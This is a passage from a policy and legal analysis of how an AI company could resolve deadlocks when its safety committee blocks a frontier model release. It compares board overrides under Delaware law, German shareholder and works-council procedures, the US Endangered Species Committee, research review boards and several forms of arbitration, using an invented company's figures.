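Stockholders can remove the committee members from the board. Under section 141(k), the holders of a majority of the shares can normally dismiss any director without giving a reason, so a founder with majority control can easily end a deadlock this way. One defence is a staggered board, whose directors come up for election in different years. Stockholders can remove these directors only for cause, unless the charter says otherwise. Another defence is a special class of stock that elects particular directors, whom only the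 holders of that class can remove without cause. A body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which already elects directors, could hold such stock and choose the whole committee.

Adding directors can also make an override easier. If the invented company adds three people who are certain to favour release, the board grows to twelve. A two-thirds majority is then eight votes, so management needs only five of the original six, and the chance of an override rises from 26% to 66%. If the threshold is three quarters, management needs nine votes, and an override that was impossible with nine directors has a 26% chance. The charter should fix the size of the board, because Section 141(b) otherwise leaves it to the bylaws.

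Under section 141(d), charters can also give some directors more votes than others, and every threshold is then based on votes, not the number of directors. If the chief executive had four votes and always favoured release, management would need eight of twelve votes under a two-thirds rule. It would get them 74% of the time, even with all three committee members still opposed. The same provision can protect the committee: if each of its members had two votes and everyone else had one, it would hold half the votes and could defeat even a simple majority.

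A determined board may still find a loophole the drafters missed, such as releasing the model through a subsidiary. But if the easy loopholes are closed, directors who want to get around the committee at least have to do it openly.

### An appeal to shareholders

Section 111(4) of the German Stock Corporation Act deals with almost the same problem. The bylaws or the supervisory board must list types of transaction that need the supervisory board's consent, and the release of a frontier model could presumably be one of them. If the supervisory board refuses, management can ask a general meeting of shareholders to consent instead, which requires at least three quarters of the votes cast. The statute sets this threshold, so neither board can change it, and the company's bylaws can't raise it or add further conditions.

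Three quarters of the votes cast may be much less than three quarters of all shares. If the holders of 60% of the shares vote, 45% of all shares are enough. One founder with a large stake could win the vote alone.

Shareholders are poorly placed to decide on a model release. A German general meeting needs about a month's notice, so the invented company would probably be past day 31 before anyone voted. Management and the supervisory board would also have to explain the danger to thousands of people, and a paper describing how a model could help attack a power grid should not go to every shareholder. Above all, shareholders profit from a release while most of the harm would fall on others. When a large transaction with related parties goes to the general meeting, section 111b of the act bars those parties from voting. If an AI company similarly barred everyone with a financial interest in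 a release, it would exclude all its shareholders.

### The Endangered Species Committee

The Endangered Species Committee, nicknamed the "God Squad", exists only to decide whether to override US protections for endangered species. The statute, reproduced in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7. Interagency Cooperation*, requires federal agencies to ensure that what they do, fund or authorise is not likely to jeopardise an endangered species. If wildlife officials find that a project would jeopardise a species and nobody can find a workable alternative, the agency can ask the committee for an exemption. The committee has seven voting members, according to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee*. Six are senior federal officials and the seventh represents the affected state.

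An exemption under the ordinary procedure needs five votes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Committee review and final determinations* requires the committee to decide within 30 days of receiving a report on the case. The Code's *Committee meetings* (2016) sets the quorum at five members, so if only five attend, all of them must vote for the exemption to grant it.

The law does not require the objectors to abstain. Two federal agencies write the opinions that hold up projects, and the officials who oversee them, the interior secretary and the head of the ocean agency, both sit on the committee. If those two side with their own scientists, an applicant needs all five other votes, much as management needs all six on the invented board.

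The committee must also find that there is no reasonable alternative to the project, that the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of alternatives that would conserve the species, that it is in the public interest, and that it matters regionally or nationally. A charter could require similar findings before an override, for example that no further safeguard would meet the safety committee's concern at a reasonable cost. Directors would then have to address the safety committee's reasons before voting for the launch.

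The committee has ruled on four cases. In the late 1970s it refused to exempt a dam in Tennessee but exempted one in Wyoming (The Lens, *Trump's 'God Squad' blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico*, 2026). Congress then overrode the refusal by exempting the Tennessee dam by statute. The committee granted a second exemption in 1992, for timber sales in Oregon, and a third on 31 March 2026, for oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. The 2026 vote was unanimous (Greene, TIME, 2026).

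The 2026 exemption was granted under a separate clause, not under the five-vote rule and the findings. The clause provides that the committee "shall" grant an exemption if the defense secretary finds it necessary for national security (Congressional Research Service, *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities*, 2026). Nobody had used the clause before. The defense secretary made the finding, which in effect decided the matter before the committee met. The committee met, voted and approved the exemption in 15 minutes, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation (2026).

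An AI company could easily write the same flaw into its charter by allowing a release without the vote whenever the chief executive certifies that it is urgent for competitive or national-security reasons. A company that wants an emergency procedure would be safer shortening the notice period and keeping the supermajority threshold.

The exemption was also very broad, covering all existing leases in the area and new ones issued through 2029. Government scientists had found that, without precautions, the drilling could threaten the survival of the Rice's whale, of which about 51 remain. The Congressional Research Service noted in May that companies had so far kept to the earlier protective measures, though the Endangered Species Act no longer required them to. An equivalent override at an AI company would cover a model and all its successors for three years.

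The committee has granted three exemptions in nearly 50 years. The small number of blocked projects explains this better than the high threshold for an override. *Congress Shouldn't Weaken the Endangered Species Act*, a Common Dreams opinion article defending the law, cites a peer-reviewed study of 88,290 consultations by one of the two wildlife agencies over seven years. The agency found that a project would jeopardise a species in only two of them, and both projects went ahead in modified form.

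The override also didn't lead to a ruling on who was right. Environmental groups had sued over the scientific opinion behind the Gulf rules, but in June 2026 a court dismissed the case because the exemption had made it moot, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision*. Another court dismissed three challenges to the exemption itself because only appeals courts can hear them. The groups had also filed petitions in the appeals courts but later withdrew them, according to the law firm Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026). The remaining case, brought by oil and gas interests, is about whether the committee can attach protective conditions to an exemption, and the hearing is on 6 January 2027. A charter can avoid this argument by stating whether the board may add conditions and who may challenge an override.

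### A committee that nobody can overrule

By contrast, the federal rule for research on human subjects, 45 CFR 46.112, bars university officials from approving a study that their review board has not approved, though they may reject one that it has. The Food and Drug Administration has the same rule for the research it regulates (eCFR, *Review by institution*).

Researchers at Johns Hopkins can appeal a refusal in writing to the review board that issued it, but if the board upholds the refusal, it is final, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *109.6a Organization Policy on IRB Actions to Disapprove Research* (2020). The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Standards and Procedures* also allow appeals, but do not let the institution override the result. An AI company could copy this by letting management ask the safety committee to reconsider once, with new evidence, and giving nobody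 else the power to lift the block.

The federal rules also let a single reviewer approve some low-risk research, but only the full review board can reject it, and it must meet to do so. This helps prevent one nervous or stubborn member from blocking a study, and a safety committee could adopt the same rule whether or not anyone can override its decisions.

The absence of an override is easier to accept in research because the review board answers a narrower question. It weighs the risks to the study's participants against the expected benefits, and under HHS rules it should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge as research risks. An AI safety committee has to consider almost exactly those effects when it judges what millions of users might do with a model after release. Its judgements are more speculative, and each mistaken refusal is likely to do far more harm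 than a postponed study, so there is good reason to let somebody correct it.

### Whether the board should have the last word

Speed is the clearest advantage of a board override. A board could settle a deadlock in about two or three weeks, while the median lead on Epoch AI's index is about seven weeks. The board also doesn't need to send confidential test results to outsiders. Directors remain answerable afterwards because they are legally responsible for running the company, stockholders can usually remove them, and a recorded vote shows who took the risk.

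A board can also correct an overcautious committee, but a high threshold makes this much less likely. Suppose a block is a mistake, and each of the six other directors has an 80% chance of seeing that. The board would correct the mistake 66% of the time under a simple majority rule, but only 26% of the time under a two-thirds rule.

Now suppose the block is sound, and each of the six has a 30% chance of wrongly favouring release. If they decide independently, a simple majority rule overrides the committee only about 1% of the time, and a two-thirds rule does so less than 0.1% of the time. On these figures the simple majority looks better, because it corrects far more mistakes and adds very little risk.

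The conclusion changes if three of the six are certain to back management. The board then overrides a sound block 22% of the time under a simple majority and 3% of the time under the two-thirds rule. If committee members must abstain, it does so 66% of the time. The best reason to require a supermajority is therefore the suspicion that some directors are not judging independently, and the threshold should rise with the number of directors loyal to the chief executive.

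That suspicion is reasonable. Directors of an ordinary company owe loyalty to the company and its stockholders, who want revenue. OpenAI is an exception because its directors must consider only the mission on safety matters, but *Not For Private Gain* points out that two recent appointees to its overlapping boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

Even directors who can judge the information depend on management to supply it. Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, board committees or suitable experts. A director who accepts management's account of the tests is therefore as well protected as one who accepts the committee's, and neither has much legal reason to investigate further.

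Social pressure also matters, though it is harder to measure. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within a week he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. A director asked to vote against a chief executive's most important launch will remember that. A secret ballot would relieve some of the pressure, but nobody could then hold individual directors accountable for their votes, and that accountability is one of the main reasons for using the board.

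A board override is therefore reasonable where most directors outside the committee are independent of the chief executive and the charter protects the threshold. Where the chief executive can count on three of the six, as in the last column of the table, management wins about half the time even under a two-thirds rule. On a board like that, the committee would be better off if a body without the chief executive's allies made the decision.

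## Binding arbitration

An arbitrator's ruling, called an award, doesn't depend on board votes, so having directors loyal to the chief executive doesn't help management. But arbitration needs two parties that can sign a contract, and a safety committee is usually just part of the company, which can't arbitrate against itself. A separate legal entity, such as a nonprofit parent or a trust that owns stock, therefore has to stand in for the committee. A contract like the unpublished one between OpenAI's nonprofit and its company could contain an arbitration clause.

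### From the block to the award

The agreement should first settle who can start a case. If the default is to hold the release, management will file to get the hold lifted. If the default is to allow the release, the committee has to file quickly. Letting either side file after, say, five days of failed talks covers both situations. The filing can include the committee's written reasons and management's reply, both of which a board override would also need.

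Choosing the arbitrators can take longer than hearing the case. Each side commonly names one person and those two pick a chair, which may take weeks. None of the three would yet be cleared to read test results that might show how to make a pathogen more dangerous. A developer should therefore appoint a standing panel of perhaps six people before any dispute arises, check them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and have them sign confidentiality agreements. Three of them would hear each case and read the most sensitive evidence on the developer's premises.

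The agreement must also set the standard of review, limit the award to one version of the model, and state whether the arbitrators may impose terms that neither side proposed. At the hypothetical company, arbitrators with that power could order 60 days of restricted access, or 45 days followed by a new test.

In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act gives the winner a year to ask a court to confirm the award. A confirmed award has the force of a court judgment, and a judge can punish defiance as contempt. Confirmation may be too slow if management is about to release the model anyway, so the committee's side would also need to seek an emergency order.

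The loser has three months to ask a court to set the award aside. The act's grounds for doing so are corruption or fraud, evident partiality, serious misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, and arbitrators exceeding their powers. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the parties can't add to these grounds by contract. The award therefore stands even if the arbitrators misread a test and wrongly conclude that a model can't help anyone build a weapon. A company that wants such errors reviewed has to provide for an appeal within the arbitration, for example by letting the panel's other three members hear it within two weeks.

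### Three forms of outside decision

In conventional arbitration, the arbitrators hear both sides and impose whatever terms they think right. This suits a conditional block, because the right answer may well be a safeguard or a test date that neither side suggested. The standard complaint is that this form of arbitration discourages serious bargaining. *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (Powers, 2015) describes a "chilling effect" in which both sides expect a compromise and take extreme positions to shift it in their favor.

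*A Comparison of Arbitration Procedures for Risk Averse Disputants* (Armstrong, 2004) shows that, in its model, the two sides' demands move apart without limit if arbitrators partly average them, however much both sides dislike risk. If arbitrators give half the weight to their own view and half to the midpoint between the demands, the award rises by one day for every four the committee adds to its demand. Asking for 330 days instead of 90 would therefore gain the committee 60 days.

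Real arbitrators seem harder to manipulate. Bazerman and Farber found in *Arbitrator Decision Making* that when the offers were far apart, arbitrators gave more weight to the facts and less to the offers, although the offers still had some influence. A demand for 330 days would probably gain the committee much less than 60.

Expert determination is a narrower process in which the two sides put a factual question to a specialist and agree to be bound by the answer. They might ask whether a new filter stops 99% of requests for help with a listed pathogen. The specialist can run the test and report within days, without a formal hearing. This works only if the sides have already agreed what follows from each answer, such as that the committee lifts its block if the filter reaches 99%. Testing the filter won't settle a dispute over whether 99% is good enough. Courts often treat the specialist's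 answer as a term of the contract rather than an arbitration award, so the drafters should state which they intend.

In final-offer arbitration, each side submits one proposal and the arbitrator must choose one without changing it. Powers traces the idea to a 1966 article by Stevens, who hoped that the fear of losing outright would push both sides towards the middle. Major League Baseball adopted it for salary disputes in the 1970s, and various American states use versions of it for workers who are not allowed to strike, such as police and firefighters.

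### How far apart final offers end up

Stevens's hope was only partly justified. Farber's *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* (1980) works out what each side should offer if it doesn't know what the arbitrator thinks. Brams and Merrill's *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (1983) finds that for most common probability distributions the best offers are at least two standard deviations apart.

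Suppose the only issue at the invented company is how many days restricted access should last. The arbitrator has a preferred number and will choose whichever offer is closer to it. Neither side knows the number, but both believe it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 60 days and a standard deviation of s. Both sides are risk-neutral, so they care only about the expected number of days, which management wants to be as low as possible and the committee wants to be as high as possible.

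Now suppose the offers are balanced around 60 and the committee considers asking for one more day. Its offer wins half the time, so it expects to gain half a day. But the higher offer also moves the midpoint between the two offers up by half a day. If the arbitrator's number falls in that half-day strip, management's offer now wins instead, and the committee loses the whole gap between the offers. The chance of this is half the height of the bell curve at its centre, which is 1/(s√(2π)). The committee stops raising its offer when the gain and the loss are equal:

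1/2 = gap × 1/2 × 1/(s√(2π))

gap = s√(2π) ≈ 2.5s

Management faces the same trade-off in the other direction. Offers of 30 and 90 days are 60 days apart, which fits an s of about 24 days. If the committee asked for 100 days instead of 90, it would lose more often, and the expected result would fall from 60 days to about 59. Asking for 80 would also lower the expected result to about 59, because winning more often would not make up for getting fewer days with each win.

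Uncertainty about the arbitrator's number keeps the offers apart. If s were 6 days, they would be only about 15 days apart. If both sides knew the number, they would both offer it, and final-offer arbitration would give the same result as conventional arbitration, a finding Powers attributes to Crawford (1979). A developer can reduce s by writing down the criteria that arbitrators must apply and letting both sides read earlier awards.

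In Farber's model, however, less uncertainty also shrinks the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to arbitration, because there is less of a gamble to avoid. *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* also finds that the more risk-averse side makes the more moderate offer and wins more often, but that negotiated settlements tend to favor the other side. At an AI company, the more risk-averse side is probably the committee, because 60 days too few might contribute to a disaster, whereas 60 days too many would cost management $1.2 billion on the invented figures. The committee might therefore settle for 50 days to avoid the risk of getting 30.

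Overconfidence can prevent a settlement. If each side at the invented company gave its own offer a 70% chance of winning, the committee would expect 72 days from arbitration and management 48, so no number of days would satisfy both. But in other work, Bazerman and Farber argue that different expectations alone don't explain why labour negotiations break down.

The model also depends on how arbitrators choose. In *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior* (1984), Farber and Bazerman asked practising arbitrators to decide 25 hypothetical cases, and the answers strongly supported the assumption that arbitrators pick the offer closest to their own view. *Response to “Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration”*, a reply to Brams and Merrill, counters that final offers work very well if arbitrators decide differently.

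Brams and Merrill later proposed a fix in *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration*. If the arbitrator's preferred number lies between the two offers, the arbitrator must pick the closer offer. If both offers lie on the same side of that number, the arbitrator imposes it. In their model, the offers then meet in the middle, but Armstrong noted in 2004 that neither this method nor similar hybrids seemed to have been used.

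### When there is no middle

All of this assumes that the dispute is about a number, or something that can be reduced to one. A yes-or-no decision on release leaves no room for compromise. If the committee believes that nobody outside the company should ever use a model, it can't moderate its offer without giving up its position, and neither can management. The arbitrator then picks a winner, and the threat of losing outright no longer brings the sides closer.

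Even when the dispute is about a number of days, an offer's distance from the right number can be a poor measure of how good it is. Suppose engineers need 60 days to repair a filter. Restricting access for 30 days would end with the filter still broken, while restricting it for 90 would waste a month but prevent the harm. In the model, the two offers are equally far from the right answer, but a sensible arbitrator would readily choose 90 days. A committee that expected this could ask for considerably more time than it needed.

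Most real blocks would also involve several conditions, such as a period of restricted access, a better filter and an outside test. Stevens warned that an arbitrator who had to choose between whole packages might find both unworkable. Powers disagrees. In his model, two sides disputing two issues do best to make reasonable offers on both. If the arbitrator's views on the two issues are equally uncertain and have a correlation of 0.5, the offers on each issue are about 2.2 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.5 when the arbitrator rules on each issue separately. But Powers assumes that both sides put the same value on each issue, while management and a safety committee disagree largely because they value the issues differently.

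Another, more basic reason to avoid final offers here is that they can make awards less accurate. In the model in *Conventional versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (Fluet and Gabuthy, 2014), final offers reduce what the parties spend on misleading the arbitrator but lead to larger errors, so conventional arbitration is better when accuracy is highly valuable. Samuelson (1991) similarly found that when each side has private information, final-offer results respond only crudely to the merits of the case. A wrong award on a dangerous model could do far more harm than one that overpays a baseball player. Final offers make sense only once the committee has accepted that the model can be released and the two sides are arguing about dates.

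### How long a ruling takes

Some industries get outside rulings fairly quickly, despite arbitration's reputation for being slow. In Britain, the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996 gives either side of a construction contract the right to send a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. The parties have seven days to appoint the adjudicator and refer the dispute. The adjudicator then has 28 days to decide, or up to 42 if the side that referred the dispute agrees. Large international projects often use contracts written by FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers. Its 2017 contracts provide for a standing board that follows the project from the start and has 84 days to decide a dispute.

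The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a leading arbitration institution, has an emergency procedure for interim orders and an expedited procedure for final awards.

| Procedure | Time allowed | Effect of the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| ICC emergency arbitrator (2021 rules) | 15 days from receiving the file | Interim, and the full tribunal can change it |
| UK construction adjudication | 28 days from referral | Binding until a court or arbitrator rules finally, or the parties agree |
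| FIDIC dispute board (2017 contracts) | 84 days from referral | Binding at once, and final if nobody objects within 28 days |
| ICC expedited procedure (2021 rules) | Six months from the case management conference | Final award |

The ICC's expedited procedure has a six-month time limit, which the ICC can extend. Ordinary ICC cases take about two years on average. Even six months is nearly four times as long as the median lead on Epoch AI's index.

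If the invented company's management files on day 1, an emergency arbitrator could rule before day 20. An adjudicator on the British timetable would rule by day 35, four days after the default rule takes effect. A FIDIC board would take until about day 84. If the default is a hold, management could win at that point and gain only six days. If the default is permission to release, the model would already have been on general release for more than seven weeks.

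A standing panel that knows the developer's tests should be able to match the British timetable. It would save the week spent on appointments, and the evidence would already exist because the committee had to review it before blocking the release. An AI company could reasonably require a ruling within 21 days of filing. However, a short deadline could favour management, whose staff ran the tests and know where to find the evidence.

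### A provisional award when the release is permanent

British adjudication is quick because it is provisional. A customer wrongly ordered to pay a builder can recover the money in court afterwards, unless the builder has gone bankrupt. A wrong decision about a model can be harder to reverse, because weights published under a provisional award can't be recalled if the final award forbids their release.

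A provisional hold is different because it delays the release but leaves the final decision open. If delay costs $20 million a day, a 28-day hold costs $560 million. That is worth paying if the hold lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than 0.56 percentage points. The agreement should therefore let arbitrators order a provisional hold, but allow a provisional release only in a form that the developer can undo. For instance, they could allow access for more vetted users, or monitored access through the developer's own servers until a set date. Even this is not fully reversible, because the developer can't take back an answer that helped someone design a weapon.

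Arbitrators often ask the party that wins an interim order to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong. A safety committee has no money, and a nonprofit parent might hesitate to risk half a billion dollars for a four-week delay. The agreement should waive this requirement, because otherwise the right to ask for a hold would be of little use.

### Whether directors may give the decision away

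Delaware law puts the board in charge of the company, and for a while it was unclear how much of that authority a board could give up by contract. The leading dispute concerned Moelis & Company, an investment bank. Just before going public in 2014, it agreed not to take 18 kinds of action, including borrowing more than $20 million, without the consent of its founder and chief executive. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (Davis, Duffy et al., 2026) reports that another provision ensured the founder's nominees would hold a majority on any board committee. A founder with that right at an AI company could control the safety committee through those nominees, and so would not need the power to override it.

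A stockholder sued nearly nine years later. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, struck down most of the provisions the stockholder had challenged. It held that the agreement was an arrangement for governing the company rather than an ordinary commercial contract, and that provisions limiting the board in this way had to be in the charter. A contract that let arbitrators decide which models a company may release would have been open to the same objection.

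Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding Section 122(18), in force since 1 August 2024. It allows a company to promise a stockholder that it won't take certain actions without the approval of "one or more persons or bodies". According to the synopsis of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), these contracts can send disputes to arbitration. The words "persons or bodies" seem broad enough to include a panel of arbitrators. A trust or nonprofit that owns stock in an AI company could therefore sign such a contract and use it to defend the safety committee's decision to block a release.

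In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision without ruling on whether the agreement's provisions were valid. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) explains the reasoning. A provision is void if the company could never lawfully adopt it, and voidable if the company could have adopted it properly. Moelis could have put the same provisions in its charter, so they were at most voidable, and the stockholder had sued long after the three-year limit. The court allowed that someone might still challenge how the provisions work in particular circumstances.

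The charter therefore remains the safest place for an arbitration clause. No court has said that a charter may let arbitrators decide model releases, but the Supreme Court's reasoning suggests that it may. A contract under section 122(18) is easier to adopt because it doesn't need a stockholder vote, but the stockholder must give the company something in return, and a term that contradicts the charter is unenforceable against the company. The section also covers only contracts with stockholders in that capacity. A company can sign a similar contract with an outsider under its general power to make contracts, but that power doesn't set aside the board's authority as section 122(18) does.

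The most serious weakness is that an award may conflict with the directors' fiduciary duties. The section provides remedies only against the company, and the synopsis states that directors keep these duties even when they decide whether to perform a contract or break it. If arbitrators upheld a block, directors could argue that obeying the award would breach those duties, and a court might refuse to enforce it. This risk mainly affects awards that protect the public by upholding a block, because an award that lifts a block doesn't oblige the board to release anything.

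The statute could also help management. Hiatt (2025) notes that companies often use such agreements to keep a preferred shareholder in control after that shareholder's voting power shrinks. A founder could obtain a promise that the company will not delay any release without the founder's consent, which would conflict with the committee's power to block releases. The synopsis confirms that a charter can forbid specific types of contract under section 122(18), so an AI company's charter should forbid this type.

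### Secrecy, neutrals and fees

Arbitration is usually private, which suits a case about how a model might help attack a power grid. But privacy also means the public may never learn that a committee objected to a model that millions of people now use. The panel could publish each award after a few months, without the dangerous details. Outsiders could then see how often the committee loses, and arbitrators in disputes at other companies would have past awards to follow.

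Finding suitable arbitrators is harder. Few people can assess a frontier model's test results, and many of them work for a developer, own its stock or advise a rival. Staff at METR or Apollo Research would be natural candidates, but both organisations already assess OpenAI's models and might have to give evidence in a dispute there. Even a panel of six can be too small. If two members are unavailable and another has just joined a competitor, the remaining three can hear the case, but nobody is left to hear an appeal.

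The developer will almost certainly pay the arbitrators, because the committee has no money of its own. Armstrong points out that professional arbitrators have good reason to decide cases in ways that keep them acceptable to future disputants. This encourages them to be fair to both sides when a union and an employer each have a say in the next appointment, but to favour management when it alone controls reappointment. Giving the committee an equal say removes that bias, but may tempt arbitrators to split the difference or let the sides take turns winning, whatever the evidence. Researchers on labour disputes have also long worried that parties with easy access to arbitration stop bargaining seriously.

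A developer can reduce these pressures by paying arbitrators a fixed annual fee, whether or not any disputes arise, and appointing each for a single term. An outside institution could choose the chair. Arbitrators should disclose their other income from the industry, since a hidden business tie can give the losing side grounds to have the award set aside. But single terms use up a small pool of experts quickly. A panel of six with three-year terms needs six new members every three years, and if several developers followed the same rule, they might soon run out of qualified people whom none of them had paid.

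## The conciliation board in German works-council law

In Germany, a conciliation board settles many disputes between employers and works councils. Both sides have seats and votes on the board, and only the chair has to be neutral. An AI developer that copied this design would rely less on the small pool of independent AI experts than one that needed three neutral arbitrators for every case.

Under the Federal Ministry of Justice's *Works Constitution Act* (2001), staff can elect a works council in any establishment that normally has at least five permanent employees. Elections are by secret ballot, usually every four years. On some subjects the council has a right of co-determination, so the employer needs its agreement before acting. On others the employer only has to inform or consult it. The Act forbids industrial action between the employer and the council. When talks fail, the council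 can't call a strike, but it can go to the conciliation board, the *Einigungsstelle*.

### Setting up a board

The employer and the council must meet at least once a month and discuss their differences "with an earnest desire to reach agreement". According to ArbG München's *Rechtsschutzbedürfnis für Bildung einer Einigungsstelle* (2021), a ruling by Munich's labour court, neither side can have a board without first trying to negotiate, unless the other side refused to talk. LArbG München's *Bestellung einer Einigungsstelle* (2021), from the higher labour court in the same city, adds that each side may judge for itself whether talks have failed, as long as its view isn't plainly unfounded.

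An AI company would need both rules. The first stops a safety committee or management from skipping the talks. The second matters most if releases are allowed by default, because management could otherwise keep proposing more meetings until the launch date.

The Act doesn't fix the number of members, but each side commonly appoints two or three. If the two sides can't agree on the number or on a chair, either can ask the labour court to decide.

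Section 100 of the Labour Courts Act speeds up this court procedure. A professional judge decides alone, and the parties may get only 48 hours' notice of the hearing. The court should deliver its decision within two weeks of the application and must do so within four. The losing side then has two weeks to appeal to the higher labour court, whose decision is final.

The judge can refuse to set up a board only if it would plainly have no authority over the dispute. Grambow (2025) gives the example of an employer that denies it is planning the kind of business change that calls for a board. The court sets one up anyway unless the employer is obviously right. An employer can still gain some time by appealing. In LArbG München (2021), a dispute over electronic time recording, the employers appealed against a lower court's order of 29 March, arguing that the works council had no co-determination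 right on which to base its request.

The choice of chair causes trouble because the chair may cast the deciding vote. Arbeitsgericht Hamburg (2026), a redacted ruling by the city's labour court in a case from 2020, describes a works council that rejected the employer's candidate. He had recently chaired another board on duty rosters for the same parties, and his vote had decided the award. The council said that award gave the employer almost everything it wanted. The court still found the employer's applications well founded.

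Either side can also challenge a chair for bias. In *Ablehnung des Vorsitzenden einer Einigungsstelle wegen Befangenheit* (2010), the Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's highest labour court, ruled that the local labour court decides such challenges and that its decision cannot be appealed. Ruling out appeals saves time, but a company with no labour court to turn to would have to name someone else to hear the challenges.

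### From the first vote to the award

The board hears both sides in person and then votes without the chair. If each side votes as a bloc, the vote is tied, and the members resume their discussion and vote again with the chair. A majority is enough to decide. The chair then signs the written award and sends it to both parties.

On subjects where the board's award is binding, neither side can prevent a decision by staying away. If the employer appoints nobody, or its members ignore a proper invitation, the chair and the members appointed by the council decide. On any other subject, the board acts only if both sides want it to, and its award binds them only if both accept it, either in advance or afterwards.

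The standard of review is fair discretion (*billiges Ermessen* in the German text that the legal publisher Haufe reproduces). The board has to give due weight to the interests of the business and the affected employees. It can choose among many reasonable solutions, and a court won't replace its choice with one the judges prefer.

A side that thinks the board exceeded this discretion has two weeks from receiving the award to challenge it in the labour court. If the board exceeded its authority by ruling on a subject where the council has no co-determination right, the award is void and either side can challenge it at any time, as Haufe explains. A release procedure could use the same distinction. Management would have two weeks to challenge a condition as unreasonable, but there would be no deadline for challenging an award that released a model the board had no power to release.

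The employer pays the board's costs. The chair and outside members receive a fee, but members who work at the establishment get nothing extra. Outside members must receive less than the chair, and courts commonly accept 70% of the chair's fee. If the chair charged €20,000 and the works council sent three outside members, their fees would total €62,000. The invented company, which loses $20 million for each day of delay, would lose about that much in five minutes.

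The employer can't easily keep the other side's costs down either. Landesarbeitsgericht Nürnberg (2017) concerned a works council that had appointed a union representative and two lawyers from the firm that represented it. According to the ruling, courts following the Bundesarbeitsgericht's case law do not examine whether a paid outside member was necessary. This would help a safety committee with no budget more than almost any other German rule, because the committee could bring three specialists whom management had to pay but hadn't chosen.

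### What the employer may not do in the meantime

On co-determination matters, the German default is to hold a measure until the works council consents. Haufe states that the employer needs this consent in advance, and that a measure taken without it has no effect on employees. A worker could therefore ignore a new rule that the employer had imposed alone. This sanction wouldn't carry over to a model release, because a model released without the safety committee's consent would still work for customers and for anyone who wanted to misuse it.

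The second sanction is a court order stopping an employer that acts without the works council's consent on the subjects listed in section 87 of the Act. The Bundesarbeitsgericht recognised in 1994 that a council can demand such an order, and in urgent cases a labour court can issue an interim one within days. Section 23 caps the fine for defying an order at €10,000 per violation. An AI company with a day's revenue at stake might pay that and proceed, so a charter or contract would need penalties in proportion to the value of the launch.

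Section 87 contains no exception for urgent business. However, the Act allows a ship's master to take temporary measures before the crew's representatives agree, if the smooth operation of the ship urgently requires them. If the final arrangement is different, the shipping company must compensate crew members for any losses the temporary measures caused.

German employers also have more freedom when they hire or transfer individual people. An employer with urgent reasons can go ahead provisionally even if the council has refused its consent. The employer must tell the council at once and, if the council disputes the urgency, has three days to apply to the labour court. If the court rules against the employer, the hire or transfer ends two weeks after the ruling takes effect.

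AI developers could adapt this rule for steps they can undo. Management might, for instance, add 50 vetted users during a dispute if it filed a case within three days. The side that wants to act has to go to court, so a safety committee that lacks staff wouldn't have to find lawyers at short notice.

### What the board cannot forbid

The list in section 87 covers the running of the workplace, including working hours, overtime, bonus rates, accident prevention and technology designed to monitor employees. The board can impose rules on these subjects against the employer's wishes. For instance, it might decide which data a monitoring system records, who can see them and when the employer must delete them.

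Larger business changes follow a different procedure. If a company with more than 20 employees wants to close a plant, merge two sites or introduce entirely new working methods, and the change may seriously harm staff, it must first inform and consult the works council. The two sides then negotiate over whether, when and how to make the change. If they cannot agree, either can ask the Federal Employment Agency to mediate, and after that either can take the dispute to the board.

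Under section 112, the board can only mediate over the change itself, and if mediation fails, the employer can proceed. The board can, however, impose a social plan, which compensates employees for lost income, moving costs and other disadvantages. The plan must not burden the company unreasonably or endanger its survival.

The employer must still try to reach an agreement before making the change. If it doesn't, employees who lose their jobs or suffer other financial harm are entitled to compensation under section 113. Germany's regional labour courts disagree over whether a works council can also get an order that stops the change until the attempt is complete. Such an order delays the change but doesn't give the council a veto.

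A works council has even less say over a product. The Act lists production and investment programmes among the financial matters that a company with more than 100 employees must discuss with a finance committee, whose members the works council appoints. If management withholds information about these programmes, the conciliation board can order it to disclose it. But the board can't decide whether the company sells the product. A board that could stop a model release would therefore have much more power than the German one. In German law, the supervisory board has the closest thing to a veto over business decisions, though management can appeal its refusal to the shareholders under section 111(4) of the Stock Corporation Act.

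A rule copied from section 112 would let an AI company choose when to release its model, but the conciliation board could order it to pay for stronger monitoring or to compensate victims. Management would have some reason to be careful, because a more dangerous release would cost the company more. However, redundancy pay works in Germany because the losses are fairly predictable and the employer can usually afford them. Nobody could write a social plan for an engineered epidemic, and a rule that protects the company's survival would cap compensation in the cases where the harm was greatest.

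An employer and a works council can agree to give the board more power than the statute does. Under Section 102(6), they can make every dismissal subject to the council's approval and send disputed refusals to the board. Without such an agreement, the council has a right to be heard on dismissals and can object on certain grounds, but it can't forbid one. An AI company and its nonprofit parent could sign a similar agreement about releases. It would raise the same questions about directors' duties as an arbitration clause.

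### AI tools at work

German law already covers some disputes about AI, though only AI that employees use or that employers use on them. An employer must inform the works council in good time about plans to use AI in working procedures. If AI helps to draw up guidelines for hiring, transferring or dismissing people, the council's usual co-determination rights still apply. If the council has to assess an AI system, the Act deems an outside expert necessary, so the employer can't dispute the need for one.

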